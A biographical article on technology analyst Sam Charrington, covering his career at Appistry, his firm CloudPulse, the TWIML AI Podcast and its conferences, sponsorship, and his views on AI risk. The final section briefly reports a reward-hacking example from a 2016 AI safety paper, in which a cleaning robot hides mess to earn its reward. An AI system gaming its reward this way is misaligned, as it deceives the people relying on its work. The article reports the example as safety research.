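# Sam Charrington: from technology industry analyst to host of the TWIML AI Podcast

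## Engineer and software executive: AT&T to Appistry

Sam Charrington is an American technology analyst and the host of the TWIML AI Podcast, an interview show about artificial intelligence. The show began in mid-2016 as This Week in Machine Learning & AI, according to TWIML, the company he built around it and named after its initials. He was still the host in August 2026, when StationLM's *Sam Charrington*, a page in a podcast index, listed episode 773. TWIML's own biography page, *Sam Charrington*, describes him as an industry analyst, adviser and commentator. Before taking on these roles, he was an executive at a software company. He has therefore explained new technology to businesses as a seller, then as a paid adviser, and then as an interviewer.

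In the technology industry, a vendor is a company that sells technology products to other organisations. An industry analyst studies a technology market and sells research or advice to the companies that buy or sell in it. Cloud computing means running software on a shared pool of servers, often rented from a provider such as Amazon, so that a customer can add or drop capacity as needed. Charrington defined machine learning as "an algorithmic approach to building predictive software using data" in *Behind the Buzzwords in Tech with Sam Charrington* (2022), a podcast interview with Cindy Moehring for the University of Arkansas's business school. For example, an algorithm given many pictures labelled "dog" or "cat" produces a program that can label new pictures, without anyone writing the rule for telling the animals apart.

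### AT&T and Plumtree

Moehring introduced her guest by listing his employers: AT&T, Plumtree Software, Tsunami Research and Appistry. Charrington replied with a story in three stages, which he tied to successive waves of technology.

Charrington started as an engineer at AT&T, where he helped businesses get onto the internet. "We're talking about pipes," he told Moehring, meaning the basic connections, before anyone worried much about what would travel over them. He then worked at a start-up that helped people use the web to find information inside their own organisations. He did not name it, but the description fits Plumtree, whose main product was the corporate portal, a single website through which employees reach documents and programs kept in separate systems. *Collaborative Communication Software Applications* lists collaboration, content management and search software among Plumtree's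 other products. Charrington gave no dates for either job and no title for the second.

The details of his education also come from Charrington himself. In *The TWIML & AI CEO’s Guide to Machine Learning and AI*, a podcast from the investment firm Georgian, he mentioned two degrees in electrical engineering and graduate school at Northwestern University. He also recalled picking a book on AI out of a bargain bin while he was there. The book was his first exposure to AI, and he did little with the subject for years.

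### Tsunami Research becomes Appistry

The last two employers on Moehring's list are the same company under different names. Inknowvation's *Company Profile* dates its founding in St. Louis to 2001, under the name Tsunami Research, and Waters (2005), in *Appistry weaves "fabric" for fault-tolerant apps*, refers to "Appistry (formerly Tsunami Research)". Counting them as one reduces Moehring's four employers to three, which matches Charrington's count of three stages.

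Under its first name the company sold what it called hive computing, after the way any bee can take on any job in the hive. Network Computing's *Riding The Clustering Wave* (2004) explained that the founders had previously built a payment-processing system, and that their toolkit, HiveCreator, let programmers write business applications that ran across a group of cheap, ordinary computers and recovered from crashes automatically. Tsunami said that this could cut the cost of acquiring a system by 90% and of developing and maintaining software by 50%, but these were the company's own figures, and most of its customers were still testing the product. However, Mary Johnston Turner of the research firm Summit Strategies pointed out that hive computing did not work with existing applications, so a customer had to write the program from scratch.

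Charrington's start date at Appistry is uncertain. Vaas (2005), in *Appistrys Fabric Memory Update Echoes Grid*, quoted him in October 2005 as vice president of product management and marketing. If Moehring was right to list Tsunami Research, Charrington joined before the company changed its name to Appistry, so by May 2005 at the latest.

### How the fabric worked

By 2005 the company had dropped its bee theme and was selling Enterprise Application Fabric, or EAF. Appistry used "fabric" to mean a layer of software that sits between an application and a pool of servers and manages the servers for the application. Charrington described it to Vaas as a number of commodity-grade machines in a data centre that the customer can "manage as one entity".

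The programmer writes the application as though it will run on a single computer. The fabric then distributes the work, across 100 or more machines according to InternetNews' *Appistry Updates Virtual App Framework*. The application keeps its working data in a shared area called Fabric Accessible Memory, which stores each item in the memory of several computers. If one machine fails, copies of its data remain on others, and the fabric completes the transactions already submitted. To add capacity, the administrator connects a bare machine, and the software installs an operating system and the fabric on it and adds it to the pool. Administrators can update an application without taking the servers down.

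Charrington promoted Appistry's product for how it handled failure. He told Vaas that ordinary clustering products "typically leave reliability up to the developer to implement" or assume that the customer will buy expensive fault-tolerant hardware. He grouped Appistry's competitor DataSynapse with these, and said its products were more about moving work onto machines that a company already owned and underused. Vaas printed no reply from DataSynapse.

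Two years later Appistry added a feature called Affinity, which Charrington explained using the example of GeoEye, a satellite-imaging customer with very large files. He said in Campus Technology's *Appistry Rolls Out New Fabric for SOAs* (2007) that when a request for an image arrived, Affinity would find the machine that already held the image and do the work there, "without moving the image around". The company built a product on this idea in 2010.

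In March 2008 Appistry began giving away a version of EAF for use on up to five servers or 10 processor cores. Charrington said in Campus Technology's *Appistry Launches Open Distribution Initiative* (2008) that this was not a trial copy. He said the free and paid versions did the same things for the time being, and he expected the paid one to gain features that only larger installations would need. A few years earlier the research firm Gartner had treated this kind of software as something for specialists, but Charrington said cloud computing and other trends were now "driving grid-based platforms like ours into the mainstream".

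### CloudIQ

At that point nobody agreed on what cloud computing was. In *The Blind Men and the Cloud*, a post to an online discussion group, Charrington (2008) reported on two talks he had just given at a data-centre conference. He had defined the cloud as "the evolution and convergence of many seemingly independent computing trends", but conceded that this definition did not satisfy the engineer in him. He had also read the audience a poem, written with a colleague and based on the fable of the blind men and the elephant. In the poem, six men of "Info Tech" grope at the cloud and give different answers, including hosting and grid computing, and each is partly right. His point was that people who define the cloud by one of its component technologies miss the larger change.

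This view is sensible, and it was also convenient for his employer, because a buyer who accepted Charrington's definition had a reason to consider Appistry's product. Stevie Awards' *Appistry*, an entry for a business prize, placed the company's platform "at the convergence of grid computing, virtualization and SOA" (service-oriented architecture, a way of building large systems out of separate services).

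In March 2009, Appistry renamed EAF the CloudIQ Platform and divided it in two, as Taft (2009) reported in *Appistry Launches Cloud Management Solution* for the trade publication eWeek. CloudIQ Engine did what EAF had done, running an application across many servers and keeping it running when servers failed. The new CloudIQ Manager gave a company one place to install, monitor and move its applications. An administrator could drag them from one cloud to another, including the public clouds of Amazon, GoGrid and Skytap. CloudIQ Manager also came with templates for common software such as Tomcat, which runs Java web applications.

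Charrington told Taft that the market had a gap because existing cloud tools focused on "the single application and not on the hundreds of applications" that a large company has to manage once it moves. Appistry's chief executive, Kevin Haar, said more bluntly that the cloud of the day suited start-ups with one application. Their own product, on sale that week, would fill this gap, so their remarks are not independent evidence that the gap existed. But the diagnosis does answer the objection Turner raised in 2004. A company with hundreds of working programs will not rewrite them all to suit a new platform, and Manager accepted programs as they were.

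Manager alone cost $299 per processor core per year, and Manager with Engine cost $1,599, the same price Appistry had charged for EAF. Charrington said the split made the products easier to buy because customers who wanted only the management features could pay for just those.

CloudIQ Storage followed in March 2010. Conventional systems keep files on dedicated storage equipment and run programs on separate servers, so every job starts by copying data across a network. With large files, the copying can take longer than the processing. A terabyte needs more than two hours to cross a one-gigabit-per-second link. CloudIQ Storage spread the files over the same cheap servers that did the computing. Programs are usually much smaller than the data they work on, so CloudIQ Storage, combined with Engine, sent each piece of processing to a machine that already held the relevant data. Appistry called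 this arrangement computational storage.

CRN's *Appistry Brings Storage Into Cloud Platform* also described an edition for Hadoop, a widely used open-source system for processing large data sets on many machines. Hadoop's file system kept its index of file locations in one component, and if that component failed, the whole system could no longer find its files. Appistry supplied drivers that let customers replace this file system with CloudIQ Storage, which had no such single point of failure.

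Charrington tailored his pitch to CRN's readers, who are resellers and systems integrators, the firms that assemble other companies' technology for clients. He said that storage accounted for much of the cost of applications and that the link between the two affected performance. He saw "a huge opportunity for systems integrators" to start clients on storage and sell them cloud management afterwards. He said Appistry was filling "a substantial, but pretty well-defined niche" rather than trying to rival the big storage companies, EMC and NetApp, and he hoped that integrators would offer its software alongside those companies' own.

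### The turn to genomics, and his departure

Appistry soon left that broad market for a much narrower one. In September 2011 it launched a life sciences group, according to FierceBiotech's *Emerging player in DNA analysis joins forces with U. of Missouri*. Its earlier customers had come from defence, finance and logistics; FedEx used its technology to plan delivery routes. Appistry renamed CloudIQ Ayrris/BIO and repurposed it to process the output of DNA sequencing machines, according to the company's announcement, Instrument Business Outlook's *Appistry Establishes Dedicated Life Sciences Group to Accelerate Next-Generation Sequence Analysis*.

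The technology carried over largely intact. Sequencers produce enormous files, which researchers run through a "pipeline", a chain of programs that turns raw fragments of sequence into usable results. Copying these files between machines is slow, and computational storage, which BigDATAwire (2012) described as part of Ayrris, avoided much of the copying. Haar told GEN (2012), a biotechnology magazine, that customers who had needed 24 to 72 hours and hundreds of machines for an analysis now finished in 30 minutes with far fewer. He was the chief executive describing his own company's product, and he offered no test results. The change of direction lasted, and when Sync Magazine profiled Haar in 2015, Appistry no longer considered itself a big-data company.

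Charrington left at around the time of this change. In his interview with Georgian he said that he had quit the start-up where he ran product management and marketing "six years ago". The page has no date, but he mentioned as last week's news that the researcher Moustapha Cissé would head a Google AI centre in Ghana, which places the conversation in about June 2018 and his exit in about 2012. (Another copy of Georgian's episode bears the date November 2019. It appears to be a re-release, and counting back from it would put the departure a year too late.)

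Two weaker clues suggest that he may have left slightly earlier. Around the end of 2011, Appistry hired Trevor Heritage as vice president of sales and marketing, which covered part of Charrington's old job. Instrument Business Outlook's *Trevor Heritage Joins Appistry’s Expanding Management Team of High-Profile Technology Executives* announced the hire and does not mention Charrington. Humantic AI's *Sam Charrington*, a machine-made profile that is weak evidence by itself, has "11-2011" next to the Appistry post. This is presumably when he left, since he was already speaking for the company in 2005. A departure between November 2011 and the middle of 2012 fits all the evidence.

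Timing is the only link between his exit and the genomics plan. He told Georgian that he started his own research firm, CloudPulse Strategies, because large companies faced so much data that they needed new tools to make intelligent use of it.

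## The advisory firm and the start of the podcast

CloudPulse Strategies dates from about 2012, when Charrington left Appistry. He told Georgian that the firm at first covered what he called the more established technologies of the time, cloud computing and big data (data sets too large for ordinary databases). It also covered machine learning platforms and frameworks, the software for building and running predictive models. He said he had been "neck deep in that ever since". He therefore returned to AI, years after the bargain-bin book, through the business software market.

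### What CloudPulse sold

Georgian called CloudPulse "an industry research firm" in its note on Charrington. According to the note, he researched business and consumer uses of machine learning, bringing AI products to market, and the platforms involved. At CloudPulse, he also helped technology marketers and executives to "establish credibility with data scientists, developers, and enterprise innovators", according to *Sam Charrington, This Week In Machine Learning & AI*, an author note on the technology news site VentureBeat.

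Market research and advising marketers are different jobs. A market researcher studies questions such as which platforms large companies are adopting and why. The findings are useful to both buyers and vendors, and their value depends on the researcher having no stake in the answer. An adviser to marketers works for the vendor. If a company wants to sell a tool to data scientists, the adviser might tell it which claims they will believe and which will put them off. Charrington had done this kind of work at Appistry for years, so this part of CloudPulse was close to his old job, but for other companies' products.

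Many analysts both write research and advise clients. Gordon Haff was an IT industry analyst before he joined the software company Red Hat, and the biography in his book *Computing Next* (Haff, 2013) mentions hundreds of research notes as well as advice to clients on "product and marketing strategies". The risk is that an analyst goes easy on a vendor that is paying for advice. Neither Georgian nor VentureBeat named any of CloudPulse's clients, so it is unclear how Charrington divided his time or whether such a conflict arose.

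In an interview with Georgian from about 2018, Charrington said that most traditional companies had spent the past seven to ten years collecting data in separate, incompatible systems, so their data scientists spent about a tenth of their time on modelling and nearly all the rest finding, moving and cleaning data. He was excited by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, but thought most large companies were not ready for it. He thought they could get "a ton of value" from simple techniques such as regression, which fits a line or curve to past figures to predict new ones.

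He also described a "last mile" problem. A cloud vendor's ready-made AI service, such as IBM's Watson, can do the general part of a job, but to solve its own problem a company has to train the model on its own data and often adjust the training as well. Frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch allow all of this but leave the company to build much more itself. Charrington was optimistic about platforms that sat between the ready-made services and the frameworks, though he said there was still work to do. He had pointed to a similar gap in the market when he promoted CloudIQ Manager in 2009. This time he had no product of his own to sell, but the makers of these platforms were the kind of company that wanted credibility with data scientists.

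He warned that pursuing AI for its own sake was "one of the worst things that you can do". He said a product team should first define a narrow problem whose solution would help customers. He made a partial exception for large companies, advising them to find some problems to practise on so that AI would not catch them "flat-footed".

### The weekly news show

The podcast grew out of the reading he did for this work. In TWIML's notes for the first episode (20 May 2016), Charrington wrote that he ended every week with "close to 100 tabs" of stories open in his browser about cloud computing, big data, machine learning and AI, the subjects his firm covered. He proposed to present the best ones in a weekly podcast. He had "no idea whether this will be sustainable", because the first episode had taken a lot of work.

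Although his tabs ranged more widely, all three stories in that episode were about AI. The first was Google's annual developer conference, where the company had revealed the TPU, a chip designed for machine learning. The second was Amazon's free release of the code for DSSTNE, its software for deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses networks with many layers. The third was Uber's self-driving car in Pittsburgh. Charrington also linked to things listeners could try themselves, including Amazon's code, a course on programming a robotic car and a laser scanner advertised as "for Everyone".

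The show soon settled into a regular order. For example, TWIML's notes for the 8 July episode open with "The Big Picture", which covered a White House workshop on the social and economic effects of AI, a beer brewed with AI, and two articles on seeing through AI hype. Business came next, with Google's purchase of the image-recognition start-up Moodstocks and a $38 million investment in the news app SmartNews. Charrington listed the rest in a comment on *Dueling Neural Nets, Training a Robotic Housekeeper & More* on Product Hunt, a site where people post new products for others to discuss. The research stories included using machine learning to diagnose eye disease and Alzheimer's. The technology stories were mostly new releases of programmers' tools, and he finished with projects, such as an attempt to teach an AI to write code in Python.

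He commented on the news as well as collecting it. When Microsoft added two features to Word that summer, he wrote in a newsletter for TWIML that earlier versions of one, a research sidebar, had "never proven useful". He expected the other, a more advanced spelling and grammar checker, to replace Word's standard editing tools eventually. He also predicted that many more companies would follow the pattern of B12, a start-up that built websites partly with AI, by taking a traditional service business and adding a little automation behind the scenes. He read the news as an analyst would, which helps to explain why a short programme took so long to make.

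For each episode, Charrington read the week's stories, chose among them, wrote notes with a link for each item, then recorded, edited, published and promoted the show. Episodes lasted about 25 minutes. Charrington's *Facebook's DeepText, ML & Art, Artificial Assistants* (2016), the episode of 3 June, runs for 24 minutes and 51 seconds, and others from that summer are within about a minute and a quarter of that length. In Product Hunt's *An AI-Powered Wingman for Pokémon Go, Wide & Deep Learning at Google*, he apologised for posting late about the 15 July show. He had finished editing it in an airport, published it during the flight and "been on the run since".

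By the end of July each news show was taking Charrington about 24 hours to produce, according to TWIML's newsletter, down from more than 30 at the start. That is nearly an hour of work for every minute of audio. Judging by the numbers in his show-note links, he put out 12 news shows between 20 May and 12 August, one in every week but one. The last was Charrington's *Another huge machine learning acquisition + AI in the Olympics* (2016). At 24 hours each, the 12 shows would have taken 288 hours, or more than seven full working weeks, and the true total must be higher because the early ones took longer.

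### From news to interviews

The exception was the last week of July, when Charrington ran an interview with Clare Corthell, a founding partner of the consultancy Luminant Data. He recorded it at the Wrangle Conference, a data science event, and TWIML's notes introduced it as "something new". They talked about her Open Source Data Science Masters project, how learners can get past the beginner's plateau, and what she had learned as a consultant. They also discussed the ethics of algorithms, already a recurring topic on the show.

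In that week's TWIML newsletter, Charrington said he had run the interview mostly because he lacked the time to put together a news show. He had been travelling late in the week and could not prepare a weekly news show in advance. He also had other projects, and the show was taking up his weekends. He still believed in the format, which he had created by "scratching my own itch", and was looking for ways to keep it going without interruption.

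He planned to find regular sponsors and recruit one person or a small team to help produce the show. The sponsors' money would pay for the help, but he was looking for both at the same time. He also asked readers to recommend the podcast to friends and review it on iTunes, since a larger audience would make it easier to attract sponsors.

The technology publisher O'Reilly had already approached Charrington. In July, after he mentioned one of its forthcoming books on the show, it offered all his listeners the electronic edition for free, he reported on Product Hunt. In August he gave away a ticket to O'Reilly's AI conference. He did not mention any payment, so these may have been simply mutual promotions.

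The news show came back on 5 August and again on 12 August. On 21 August, Charrington published a second interview, TWIML's *How to Build Confidence as an ML Developer with Siraj Raval* (2016). In the episode's description, he announced a permanent change: "Starting this week, we're switching to an interview format for future shows." Three weeks earlier, he had told readers that he wanted to save the news show. The burden he described then is the most likely reason he dropped it.

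Interviews solved the scheduling problem because he could record them whenever guests were available and publish them later. Travel, which had kept him from making a news show, now helped him find guests. He recorded an interview with Corthell at a conference and met Raval, a programmer who taught machine learning through online videos, on a visit to San Francisco. Charrington did not say how many hours an interview took, so it is unclear how much work he saved.

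The news show had given listeners Charrington's selection of the week's events and his opinion of them, while the interviews relied mostly on the guest's expertise, which could stay useful after the week was over. The first two guests both had advice for people learning the field, and Raval covered how to choose projects and whom to follow on Twitter. Researchers soon appeared as guests too. Charrington used Product Hunt to post the 14th interview, with Shubho Sengupta of Baidu Research on the engineering problems of very large deep learning systems, and the 15th, with Stefano Ermon of Stanford on machine learning for sustainability.

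He numbered the interviews separately, with Corthell as number one and Raval as number two. If he has kept to that sequence, episode 773 in August 2026 was the 773rd counting from Corthell's, excluding the original news shows.

### Half a million plays

On the podcast's first anniversary, in May 2017, Charrington wrote in a post for TWIML that he had started it "as a way to share what I was learning about the field". At the launch he had described it a little differently, offering listeners the best of a week's reading and not presenting himself as a learner. Both accounts can be true, because he had followed machine learning platforms since about 2012, but the research he covered on the show went well beyond the market for business software.

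In August, Charrington (2017) told his newsletter readers that the podcast would pass 500,000 plays "by the end of the hour", an average of roughly 1,100 a day since the first episode. He took the figure from SoundCloud, which hosted the audio. It counts plays, so one listener could account for dozens. He admitted that he probably would not have started the podcast if he had known what he was getting into.

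In the same newsletter he listed the technological shifts he had witnessed or taken part in: personal and portable computing, the internet, the web, mobile and the cloud. He predicted that machine learning and AI would "dwarf all of them in scope, impact and importance", even though he thought it was still early days for the cloud. His earlier jobs on the internet, the web and the cloud gave him a basis for comparison, but he didn't argue for the ranking or say when it would hold. He also had a business interest in the growth of AI, as he had once had in the growth of the cloud.

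### One business under two names

Charrington stayed with his advisory firm, CloudPulse, when he started the podcast. The notes for the 3 June 2016 episode were at a CloudPulse web address, and he began directing listeners to the podcast's own site later that month. VentureBeat identified him as the podcast's host and CloudPulse's founder. In 2019 the business podcast Minter Dialogue introduced him first as an industry analyst and then as a host.

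The podcast and the advisory firm suited each other. The podcast drew data scientists and developers, whose trust CloudPulse's clients wanted to earn, and Charrington could learn from its guests what these people thought of the tools on sale. His early accounts of why he started the show did not mention winning clients, so the fit may have been a benefit rather than a motive. The two were also legally connected, as TWIML's *Website Terms*, with a copyright date of 2021, identify the "we" behind the site as CloudPulse Strategies, a Missouri corporation.

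## TWIML as a company: podcast, conferences and community

CloudPulse was still the legal business behind TWIML in 2025, judging by the copyright notice on TWIML's *Contact* page. By then the firm had long used the podcast's initials for its other public activities.

Charrington was already using the initials in spring 2018, when he called an event the TWIML AI Summit. But TWIML's *Happy 2nd Birthday!*, posted that May, still used the podcast's full title. The third-anniversary post a year later used "TWIML" in its birthday greeting and included thanks from "the entire TWIML team". By September, Maguire (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Trends*, was introducing Charrington as the founder of TWIML.

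These dates fit what Charrington told Moehring in March 2022. He said he had started running conferences and publishing ebooks about three years earlier, and TWIML became "kind of the umbrella brand" for all of it, including the podcast. He therefore founded the podcast in 2016, about four years after the firm and about three years before the wider brand.

### From the AI Summit to TWIMLcon

The TWIML AI Summit took place on 30 April and 1 May 2018 as part of Interop ITX, a technology conference in Las Vegas. Charrington designed it for business and IT leaders who would have to make decisions about AI but would not build it themselves. In his invitation for TWIML, he called it a "two-day technology + strategy MBA in AI" and promised technical sessions without maths or code.

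He taught the introduction himself. According to his write-up for TWIML, his main point was that machine learning consists of fairly simple, single-purpose tools. Most business uses predict a value, put items into known classes, or group similar items. He then broke down common uses from several industries into these tasks.

Six other speakers covered language, computer vision, connected devices, data labelling, company culture and strategy. Three of them had already been on the podcast, including Jennifer Prendki, who drew the return on a machine learning project as an S-curve. A long exploratory phase comes first, so the value arrives later than in ordinary software work, and managers need to expect this. Friederike Schüür of Cloudera Fast Forward Labs showed a list of ways AI projects fail, such as solving the right problem too slowly to matter. The programme also included a two-hour session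 in which attendees put their own companies' problems to the speakers. Charrington wanted everyone to leave with "a decoder ring and a well-tuned BS meter".

Interop set the price and handled the logistics. Charrington conceded that the event was "pricey" and wrote that he might one day hold his own, which he did 17 months later.

The idea for the new conference, TWIMLcon: AI Platforms, came from the podcast. In autumn 2018 Charrington interviewed people who had built machine learning platforms at Facebook, Airbnb, LinkedIn and OpenAI. These platforms are shared systems that a company's data scientists use to prepare data, train models and put them into use, so that each team does not have to build its own tools. According to TWIML's *Articles*, the interviews became a podcast series, which led to an ebook and then to the conference. The first edition was at the Mission Bay Conference Center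 in San Francisco on 1 and 2 October 2019, as The New Stack announced.

Charrington explained to Maguire why companies needed such an event. Someone at a consulting firm, whom he did not name, had told him about an oil and gas company that spent $150 million on 250 experimental machine learning projects over three or four years, or $600,000 each. He said that many models from such experiments at large companies had become "shelfware", meaning that nobody used them. Since about 2018 these companies had accepted that machine learning could be valuable, and they now wanted a repeatable way to get models into daily use. The tools and practices for doing this, and for keeping the models working afterwards, are called MLOps. Charrington was promoting a conference on MLOps when he gave this account.

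The first TWIMLcon drew 350 people, according to TWIML. The keynote speakers included Andrew Ng, the founder of Landing AI, and Franziska Bell, who ran data science platforms at Uber. ML in Production's *My Top 8 Moments at TWIMLcon 2019*, an attendee's account, describes two less common formats. In "team teardown" panels, people who built a company's platform appeared with colleagues who used it. In the "unconference", attendees proposed group sessions and voted on them through an app. The Summit had been for people who did not work directly on machine learning, while TWIMLcon was for both practitioners and their managers.

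TWIML next held an online festival, TWIMLfest, in the second half of 2020, judging by where its keynote interviews appear in the podcast's list of series. TWIMLcon returned in January 2021, this time entirely online. TWIML (2021) reported that the opening day began with Solmaz Shahalizadeh of Shopify, which makes software for running online shops. She had deployed the company's first machine learning products, and she advised companies serious about their data to invest in their platforms. An attendee's recap, *What I Learned From Attending TWIMLcon 2021* (2021), covers 14 of the talks, including one on how Spotify builds its recommendations.

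Another online TWIMLcon followed, probably in 2022, since TWIML referred to the previous one as "last year" when announcing it. Charrington planned to open it by interviewing Niall Murphy and Todd Underwood, who co-wrote a forthcoming O'Reilly book on running machine learning reliably, for which he had written the foreword. This appears to have been the last edition, as TWIML announced no other in its articles up to spring 2025, and by November 2026 the main menu of its website had no heading for conferences.

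### Study groups and publications

TWIML's study groups brought together people taking the same online course, such as fast.ai's course on deep learning or Stanford's on language processing. Smaller groups formed around interests such as Kaggle's data science competitions.

It is unclear whether any of these groups still meet. TWIML advertised them on its home page in December 2025, but the text was years out of date, since it included a group for Swift for TensorFlow, a programming project that Google ended in 2021. The last clear sign of activity is from about 2023, when TWIML invited readers to weekly groups on generative AI and large language models.

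Charrington's ebooks continued the research side of CloudPulse. One of the first was about Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across a pool of servers, much as Appistry's fabric did. The Reasoning Show, another technology podcast, linked to it in the notes for a New Year episode, apparently in 2019. *The Definitive Guide to Machine Learning Platforms* came out the same year. An excerpt in TWIML's *Machine Learning Platform Case Studies* compares the systems that Airbnb, Facebook and LinkedIn had built, and explains how each company's circumstances shaped its system.

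In early 2025 Charrington returned to the subject in TWIML's *ML Platforms for the Generative AI Era*. He wrote that the early adopters he had met through the podcast were hiring data scientists and also "investing heavily in platforms and processes" to make them productive. He argued that generative AI was now where older kinds of machine learning had been in 2019, powerful but with no settled way to run it across a large company. Companies that rent a model from a supplier have different needs from those that adapt and host their own. He planned a series of articles to update the *Definitive Guide*.

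TWIML has also published a guide to retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a program finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. The guide was the latest report on TWIML's home page in December 2025. According to the summary in TWIML's *Resources*, companies that rushed to build RAG chatbots "often struggled to deliver real business value". The guide recommends using RAG for more than chatbots.

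### The Solutions Guide

In early 2021, just after that year's TWIMLcon, TWIML launched the TWIML Solutions Guide, an online directory of open-source and commercial machine learning tools. TWIML said the guide would "bring some clarity to the increasingly crowded marketplace" for MLOps products. Users could compare tools, read and write reviews, and ask a vendor for a demonstration.

The guide was also for sellers. TWIML described its mission as helping buyers and sellers understand each other, and said it worked with vendors "to help them articulate more clearly" what they were offering. This resembles the work CloudPulse had done for technology marketers, as VentureBeat described it. Such help can also benefit buyers, because a clearly described product is easier to judge. But a directory that helps vendors describe themselves can end up repeating their advertising. Some entries in *End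 to End ML Platforms*, one of the guide's category pages, are slogans, such as "Machine learning made beautifully simple for everyone" and "The Leading Enterprise MLOps Platform."

Under the guide's terms of use, TWIML might offer gift cards for reviews, but the reward could not depend on whether the review was positive. Reviewers could not write about their employer's products or those of its direct competitors. The terms also stated that a listing was not an endorsement.

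### How many people listen

Every total for the podcast's audience comes from Charrington or his company, except a count of YouTube views in *The TWIML AI Podcast*, a page from the podcast data service Pod Engine.

| Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Over 2 million plays | TWIML, anniversary post |
| Undated, text from about 2019 | Over 7 million downloads | TWIML, company description |
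| Undated | Nearly 10 million downloads | TWIML, biography of Charrington |
| March 2022 | Over 10 million downloads | Charrington, to Moehring |
| September, probably 2026 | 1,029,483 YouTube views | Pod Engine |

The show grew quickly in its second year. Charrington reported 500,000 plays in August 2017, and the total reached 2 million by the following May. The show averaged more than 5,000 plays a day over that period, about five times its earlier average.

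Later audience figures use different units, which makes growth hard to measure. A play means somebody pressed a button, but a podcast app can download an episode automatically, and the subscriber may never listen to it. YouTube views leave out everyone who uses a podcast app. None of the figures gives the number of people in the audience.

The company's numbers are also somewhat imprecise. TWIML's description of the Solutions Guide credited the podcast with "over ??? million downloads", evidently an unfilled placeholder. Charrington told Moehring in March 2022 that there should be around 600 episodes, but the 600th by the show's own numbering came out that autumn. His total of 10 million downloads is probably roughly right, but it is now more than four years old.

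### The podcast in 2025 and 2026

Charrington was still hosting the show in November 2026, and he continues to report on industry events. In May 2025 he recorded a joint episode with Shawn Wang of the Latent Space podcast at Google's developer conference. He also wrote an article on that spring's Google Cloud conference, where the company made 229 announcements by the official count.

The podcast slowed for part of 2026 and then recovered. TWIML's feed has 30 episodes between 6 May and 17 December 2025, or one every eight days on average. It has only 14 from 8 January to 12 August 2026, about one every 17 days. On 25 August Charrington returned to a nearly weekly schedule, and by 24 November, when he published episode 786, he had released 13 more, according to TWIML's episode notes.

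The conversations are much longer than the 25-minute news shows of 2016. Those from September to November 2026 run from 49 minutes to an hour and a half. Recent guests include Josh Tobin of OpenAI, on how the company builds AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence); Oliver Wang of Google DeepMind, on an image model known as Nano Banana; and Yejin Choi of Stanford, on reasoning in small language models. Some guests return after many years. Stefano Ermon, the 15th interview guest in 2016, came back in March 2026 for episode 764. He was still at Stanford but was now also chief executive of Inception Labs. He talked about the company's field, which is generating text by diffusion, the method behind many image generators.

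Of the 11 people Charrington interviewed between 9 September and 24 November 2026, 10 worked for a company, had founded one or were building a product. The other was Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI, who discussed how fast AI is improving at mathematics. Several interviews were largely about the guest's own product, including one with Diogo Almeida, whose company TypeSafe had just released a model called Jev.

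### Who pays for it

TWIML earns money from sponsors and advisory work, and it sold tickets to TWIMLcon. The amount each has brought in is unknown. TWIML says it advises "a variety of leading organizations" on AI strategy but doesn't name them. Charrington has publicly thanked some of its sponsors.

In spring 2019 Charrington made a series of episodes about a conference for developers who use TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework. The announcement thanked "the TensorFlow team" for sponsoring the series, praised the "great announcements" at the event and urged listeners to try the new version (TWIML, 2019). Readers could see that the sponsor was also the subject, but listeners who wanted to know whether TensorFlow was better than its competitors had good reason to consult other sources.

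For the 2021 conference, TWIML grouped some interviews under the title "TWIMLcon 2021 Sponsor Series". Episode 470, *ML Lifecycle Management at Algorithmia with Diego Oppenheimer*, an interview with the head of the MLOps company, probably belongs to this group. But the episode notes on the audio service Global Player mention only Algorithmia's "involvement with TWIMLcon" and a survey the company had carried out, so listeners there would not have learned from the notes that the episode was part of a sponsor's package, if it was.

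TWIML's list of series also includes several on Microsoft and one for Amazon's annual cloud conference each year from 2017 to 2022. Researchers and executives from the chip company Qualcomm appeared three times in the second half of 2025, and staff of the computer maker HPE appeared in November 2025 and again a year later. These companies do work that would interest the podcast's audience anyway, so repeat appearances are not evidence of payment. But the summaries of the episodes from September to November 2026 name no sponsors, so readers can't tell from them whether an appearance was paid for. Charrington may have thanked sponsors in the recordings.

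Sponsors could also gain customers through TWIML. Its *Privacy Policy* mentions occasional "sponsored offers" on the website and says TWIML will not give a visitor's personal data to a sponsor unless the visitor specifically agrees.

No sponsor or client is known to have changed what Charrington said about a product. Money is more likely to affect which companies he interviews and which questions he doesn't ask. The show does air doubts about the industry's products, in episodes such as *AI Agents: Substance or Snake Oil* and *Why Agents Are Stupid & What We Can Do About It*. But sponsors can accept criticism of a whole category more easily than criticism of their own product, so the interviews are better evidence of how a company thinks about a problem than of whether to buy its product.

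## What Charrington has said about the risks of AI

Charrington has published far more of his guests' opinions on the dangers of AI than of his own. His own views appear in two items from 2016, a long interview from March 2022, and notes he wrote that December, just after ChatGPT came out.

### Two items from 2016

The TWIML AI Podcast episode of 24 June 2016 included a segment on "AI safety goals for robots". In the notes, Charrington linked without comment to posts by Google and OpenAI about a new paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, on how machine learning systems might do harm by accident. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may learn to cover the mess up, a failure known as reward hacking.

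He did comment at the end of July, in his first newsletter for TWIML. OpenAI, which Elon Musk had helped to found, was hiring researchers for four special projects: detecting whether anyone was secretly using a breakthrough AI system, building a program that could win coding competitions, working on cybersecurity defence, and creating a simulation full of long-lived artificial agents. Musk often spoke of his fear of AI, and Charrington wrote that the list seemed "right out of an apocalyptic AI movie".

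This was more a joke than an argument, and it is only half fair, because two of the four projects were defensive and somebody who feared a secret AI system would want a way to detect one. In the same newsletter, Charrington's list of links he had found interesting included an answer by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, to a question about how AI might threaten humanity. Charrington didn't say whether he agreed with it.

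By about 2018 he was discussing risks more relevant to his business audience. Georgian listed "the growing importance of trust and bias" among the subjects of his interview.

### Inherent and contextual risks

Charrington gave his fullest account of the risks in March 2022, when Moehring asked him about responsible AI, the business term for efforts to make AI systems fair, explainable and accountable. He began with the benefits, saying AI could free people from "monotonous intellectual tasks", help them handle a flood of information, make organisations more efficient and advance science and medicine. He also said that people often fall back on films like *The Terminator* when they talk about the dangers of AI.

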